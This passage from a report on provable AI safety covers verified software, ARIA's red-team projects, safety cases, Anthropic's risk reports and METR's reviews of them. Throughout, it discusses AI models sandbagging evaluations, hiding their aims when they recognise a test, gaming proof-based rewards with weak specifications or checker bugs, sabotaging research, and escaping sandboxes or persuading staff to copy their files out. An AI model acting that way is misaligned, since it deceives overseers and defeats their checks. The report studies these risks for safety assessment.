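*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications. Ordinary commercial models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program meets it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the proof language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In another project, developers at the organization behind Lean used a general-purpose model to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. They also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing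 it always gives back the original data.

A proof's value depends on what it covers. Suppose an AI model writes a proof about a library, a collection of code that other programs use. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The 500-character message exploits this kind of error.

No practical amount of testing could establish this, but each part of the claim limits what it guarantees. The proof covers only the test programs, so another program that calls the library differently may still crash. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, while many faults appear only when two parts of a program change the same data at once. It does not cover inputs above the size limit. A program without memory errors can also still give a wrong answer or send a password to the wrong person.

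Such a proof would also show much less than the one for seL4, which covers everything in a detailed specification of what the code should do. The benchmark and the zlib proof suggest that AI can take over much of the specialists' work, but Ammann considers it an open question whether AI can do the same for the large systems that industry uses.

### The cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for teams that would use AI to build important software with proven security properties, to find out how far this approach can go. It expected to fund three to six of these "Blue Teams" and one independent red team to attack their work. It eventually put £22 million into eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has since kept the call for Blue Teams open, with quarterly reviews.

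The call describes an unusually fast schedule. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team, which can watch the whole process, then attacks the component for a week and reports its findings. In the eighth week the team reviews the report and picks its next target, which may be much more ambitious if AI has improved. Projects last 10 to 15 months, enough for five to eight cycles. The first were due to start on September 1, so on that schedule they would have finished only one cycle by early December 2026.

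In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first target. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over private wires and now often use the internet. A firewall with proven properties could protect these connections even if the equipment behind it is old and full of bugs.

Such a firewall could stop an attacker from changing the settings of the gas plant from the previous section. But if the plant's own AI set the output to 25 megawatts and overloaded the line, the firewall would let the instruction through because it came from an authorized source.

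Containing an AI agent comes closer to the programme's original purpose. A proof that a sandbox's software offers no way out applies to any agent inside, however it learned and whatever its goals. A shield likewise works without knowledge of the learner. The proof does not cover an agent persuading an employee to copy its files out, or harm the agent does with access its owners deliberately gave it.

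### What people still have to judge

The proof about the server uses a specification that requires only that the server never write outside the 64-byte space. A program that throws every message away would also satisfy it, and a proof checker would not detect this weakness.

Users would soon notice that their messages were missing, but some gaps are harder to see. Suppose the server confirms each message by sending back the entire 64-character space. A customer who writes 10 characters also gets back 54 left over from an earlier customer's message, which may have contained a password. The server can leak secrets this way without writing, or even reading, outside the space, so the proof is still correct.

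The property proved for zlib has the same kind of gap. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, since it would always return the original data, but it would compress nothing. The gap is harmless here because the developers were translating a real compression library. It would matter more if an AI had written the program from scratch and nobody had looked at it.

In the benchmark with 12,000 tasks, the models received ready-made specifications. The 82% therefore measures the part of the work that now takes little effort, not how often a model or a person would have written the right requirement in the first place.

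Ammann expects this to become the main bottleneck for trust. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people need to rely only on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so they need to read those carefully. If a component has 10,000 lines of code, 200,000 lines of proof and a 300-line specification, reviewers need to read only the specification and the list of assumptions.

But AI agents can produce a lot of components. Suppose they deliver 100 a week, each with 300 lines of specification, and a careful reviewer can read 500 lines a day. Reading all 30,000 lines takes 60 working days, so the organization needs 12 full-time reviewers to keep up. The reviewers also have to notice what is missing, which is harder than finding a mistake. An agent could summarize the specifications for them, but then they would have to trust its summary.

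Training may add to the problem. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's tools to train their models, and argues that a proof checker is much harder to reward hack than a set of tests, because a program has to be correct in every case, not just the tested ones. That is right as long as someone else sets the specification. A model that writes the specification can earn its reward by choosing one that is easy to satisfy, and a model that finds a bug in the checker can "prove" anything. Ammann lists proof checkers among the software that most needs verifying, because the more proofs the world relies on, the more damage an unsound checker would do.

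ARIA's red team is a sensible response to bad specifications. Attackers can ignore the specification, so they can find the leaked password that the proof didn't cover. The tools programme is also paying for ways to show reviewers surprising cases that a specification would allow. For the server, such a tool might display a 10-character message next to its 64-character reply, and most people would see the problem at once.

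Some of the choices are not technical, such as what risk is acceptable to the people a system affects. Ammann's thesis sets aside a separate line of research for that question. A regulator who receives a proof also needs to know that it describes the installed software, not an earlier version. If reviewing specifications becomes routine, people may start approving them with little thought, as can happen with a coding agent's permission requests.

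## What AI laboratories and funders rely on now

In 2026 the leading AI laboratories used tests, monitoring and expert judgment to decide whether to release models. None of their published arguments rests on a formal bound like those for conservative bandits, SafeOpt or quantilizers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular use. The practice comes from older industries. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore platform operators write a safety case for each installation. The operator states a main claim, splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reader can see which claims fail if some of the evidence is wrong.

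A theorem can be one piece of that evidence. For the gas plant, the proof supports only the claim that the controller respects the limit. The claim that the line will not overheat also depends on demand staying near the forecast and on the installed software being the software the engineers checked.

AI developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. Inability is the easiest to show because testers can watch a model fail at a task, although it may be failing on purpose. Developers can no longer rely on this argument once a newer model succeeds at the task.

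### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most explicit arguments of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes such reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself.

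Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered four dangers. It rated the risk of sabotage by AI models and of help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk of help with novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The sabotage argument rested on experience with earlier models, an assessment of the current model's behavior, evidence that the model could not have fooled that assessment, and limits on what it could do without showing its reasoning. The report included a few numbers, such as a rise of 50% or more to illustrate a "very large" increase in the chance of a global catastrophe. That figure defines how bad the harm would have to be to count and does not estimate how likely it is.

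Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* reorganized the argument into eight claims about misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Severe misalignment that is present everywhere and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
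| Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that is present everywhere | Somewhat likely |
| The list of threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

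The sixth row matters most. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned and nobody knew. It therefore relies heavily on the claim that no such model exists, which it supports with experience of earlier models, exercises in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic judges that each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall.

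Whether that step is justified depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model has hidden dangerous aims at 10%, and uses a test that misses such aims 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 2%. If it also passes a second test that is equally accurate but misses such aims for unrelated reasons, the probability falls to about 0.4%. But if a model that recognizes one test and hides its aims would do the same on the other, the second pass leaves the probability at about 2%. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, noting that models may realize they are being tested more often than it believes.

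Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview draws on similar evidence, including checks on the training data and tests of how well the model keeps secrets. This evidence is relevant, and some of it is ingenious, but nobody has a way to turn it into a failure probability δ.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. It was already basing its agreement partly on the models' limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

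A year later, the models' limited capabilities had become the main reason for thinking the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mostly because of what the models could not yet do, rather than because of safeguards or training that had made them trustworthy. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

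That last criticism is the most damaging, because passing an assessment is very little evidence of safety if a dangerous model would get much the same result as a safe one. In the landing-page example, passing the statistical test is informative because a page with an unacceptable click rate would probably fail it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the report can find holes in its argument but can't easily discover facts that the company left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

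An argument based on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's August report covered the period to July 15, and METR published its review on October 20. On that trend, the best models' time horizon grew by about 85% between those dates.

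Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that its best model was far from being able to fully automate research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

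METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers did not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

### When safeguards are not running

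A safety case assumes that the safeguards it describes are in operation, and that assumption can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a disclosure in the August report that, for eleven months, contractors exchanged 133 million messages, about 400,000 a day, with models whose bioweapon filters were off. Better statistics for the filters would not have helped, because a theorem about a filter does not show whether anyone has turned it on.

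Mowshowitz's long commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights further disclosures. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, the models' written reasoning was graded during training. Developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write what the graders like.

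These were failures of ordinary operations, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. They matter for provable methods too, because every guarantee for a deployed system depends on somebody installing the safeguard correctly and leaving it on. The laboratories have evidently not mastered this even for simple filters.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs a safety review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches one, an internal group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model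 that has reached one. Neither framework requires a proof or a numerical limit on the probability of failure.

Both companies also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic and Meta. This pilot study assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company run without its knowledge or permission.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the companies' claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If it has, the scores offered as evidence of safety are a proxy reward that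 the models have learned to game.

### Where researchers and money went

Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on improving human feedback and interpreting the insides of neural networks dominated. "Safety by design", the category closest to provable guarantees, had few papers or none, and the researchers did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to pursue it. The count leaves out unpublished work and does not measure quality, but it is consistent with the companies' risk reports.

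Governments have given theory more support. Besides ARIA, which has shifted its money towards verified software, the UK AI Security Institute funds mathematical work through its Alignment Project. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and charitable backers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The research agenda includes experiments on existing models as well as complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cryptography, so only part of the money funds work on theorems.

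MIRI, where Taylor had proposed quantilizers, moved the other way. It did so in stages:

- **2018.** MIRI announced new research directions that involved more programming, and said it would keep most results private by default.
- **2020.** It reported that these directions had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort.
- **2024.** It put policy and public communication ahead of research. It argued that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, so governments had to stop the race first. Its remaining team of mathematical researchers left that year to continue independently.

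MIRI concluded that nobody would reach a mathematical understanding of AI soon enough, but never that one was unnecessary. The speed of AI progress only partly explains this conclusion, because MIRI became disappointed with its own research in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

### Why the laboratories did not adopt provable methods

A common explanation for why laboratories chose other tools is that they and the theorists belong to separate communities. This fits quantilizers, which the developers of best-of-N apparently never cited, but it fits safe exploration poorly, because people at the laboratories knew that literature. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later helped found Anthropic, and OpenAI researchers built Safety Gym.

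Benchmarks that reward average performance explain somewhat more. Safety Gym compared algorithms by their average safety violations, and studies of best-of-N often use win rates. A method that gives up some reward to prevent a rare catastrophe looks worse on both. This affects which methods researchers develop and publish, but it can't explain the companies' risk reports, which are entirely about rare catastrophes and still contain no bound.

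Many of the methods, including SafeOpt and neural network verification, work only on small systems. But the bound on best-of-N holds for a model of any size, as do the thresholds that Learn then Test sets from a held-out sample, so a laboratory could use either now. For these two, missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle than model size. To apply the best-of-N bound to catastrophes, a laboratory would need to know how often the base model produces one, and Learn then Test would require a sample that resembles future attacks.

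The speed of progress has clearly influenced funders. ARIA cited it, and MIRI in effect did too. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow a thousandfold during a three-year doctorate, and a theorem about today's training methods may be out of date before the student graduates. Cotra adds that it is hard to bound the risk even over months, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become far more capable. But conservative bandits and SafeOpt had years to find users before any of this was urgent, in slow-changing fields such as web design and machine tuning. SafeOpt did find users, but they replaced its constants with rules of thumb.

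A company has little reason to pursue a strict guarantee if nobody requires one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the earlier commitments, Anthropic would have had to wait if it could not show its model was safe, so better methods of showing safety would have been valuable. Without those commitments, it can proceed if it judges the risk to be low.

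Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to help. To choose realistic assumptions, a theorist needs to know how a company trains and monitors its models, but companies treat much of this as a trade secret. According to Cotra, even researchers at rival laboratories find that published reports lack the detail needed to copy a safety practice.

### The dispute over theory

Cotra's priority is to gather and publish far more concrete evidence, with outside investigators forming and testing hypotheses about risk. Critics such as Hatfield-Dodds go further and regard proofs about AI in the open world as a distraction from practical engineering.

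People who still argue for theory mostly start from the weakness METR identified. Because more tests of the same kind don't remove that weakness, they want a reason to expect good behavior that doesn't depend on having observed it.

Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched in 2025 how a theorem could supply part of a safety case, an argument that a system is safe to use. They considered an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The company trains the system through debate, in which AI systems argue about a question and a judge rewards the more convincing side. The safety case needs four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate implies being mostly honest, the system stays honest in use because training continues, and the setting tolerates some mistakes.

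Complexity theory applies mainly to the step from winning debates to honesty. Researchers can try to prove that, under certain rules, honest arguments win even when checking everything would be far too much work for the judge. The other claims need experiments, or further theory about whether training explores enough strategies. The argument requires a setting that tolerates mistakes and so has no traps, which means it would not cover a system that could do irreversible harm with a single action. Buhl and colleagues presented the case as a sketch and listed the open problems it depends on.

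Researchers have also tried to estimate the number missing from the best-of-N bound. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research nonprofit, studied how to estimate the probability of outputs that random sampling would almost never produce, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their methods did better than plain sampling, and the best ones searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output. But the models they tested had at most four layers, and a single specified token stood in for a catastrophe. A laboratory would have to recognize a catastrophe spread over thousands of tokens, in a model many thousands of times larger.
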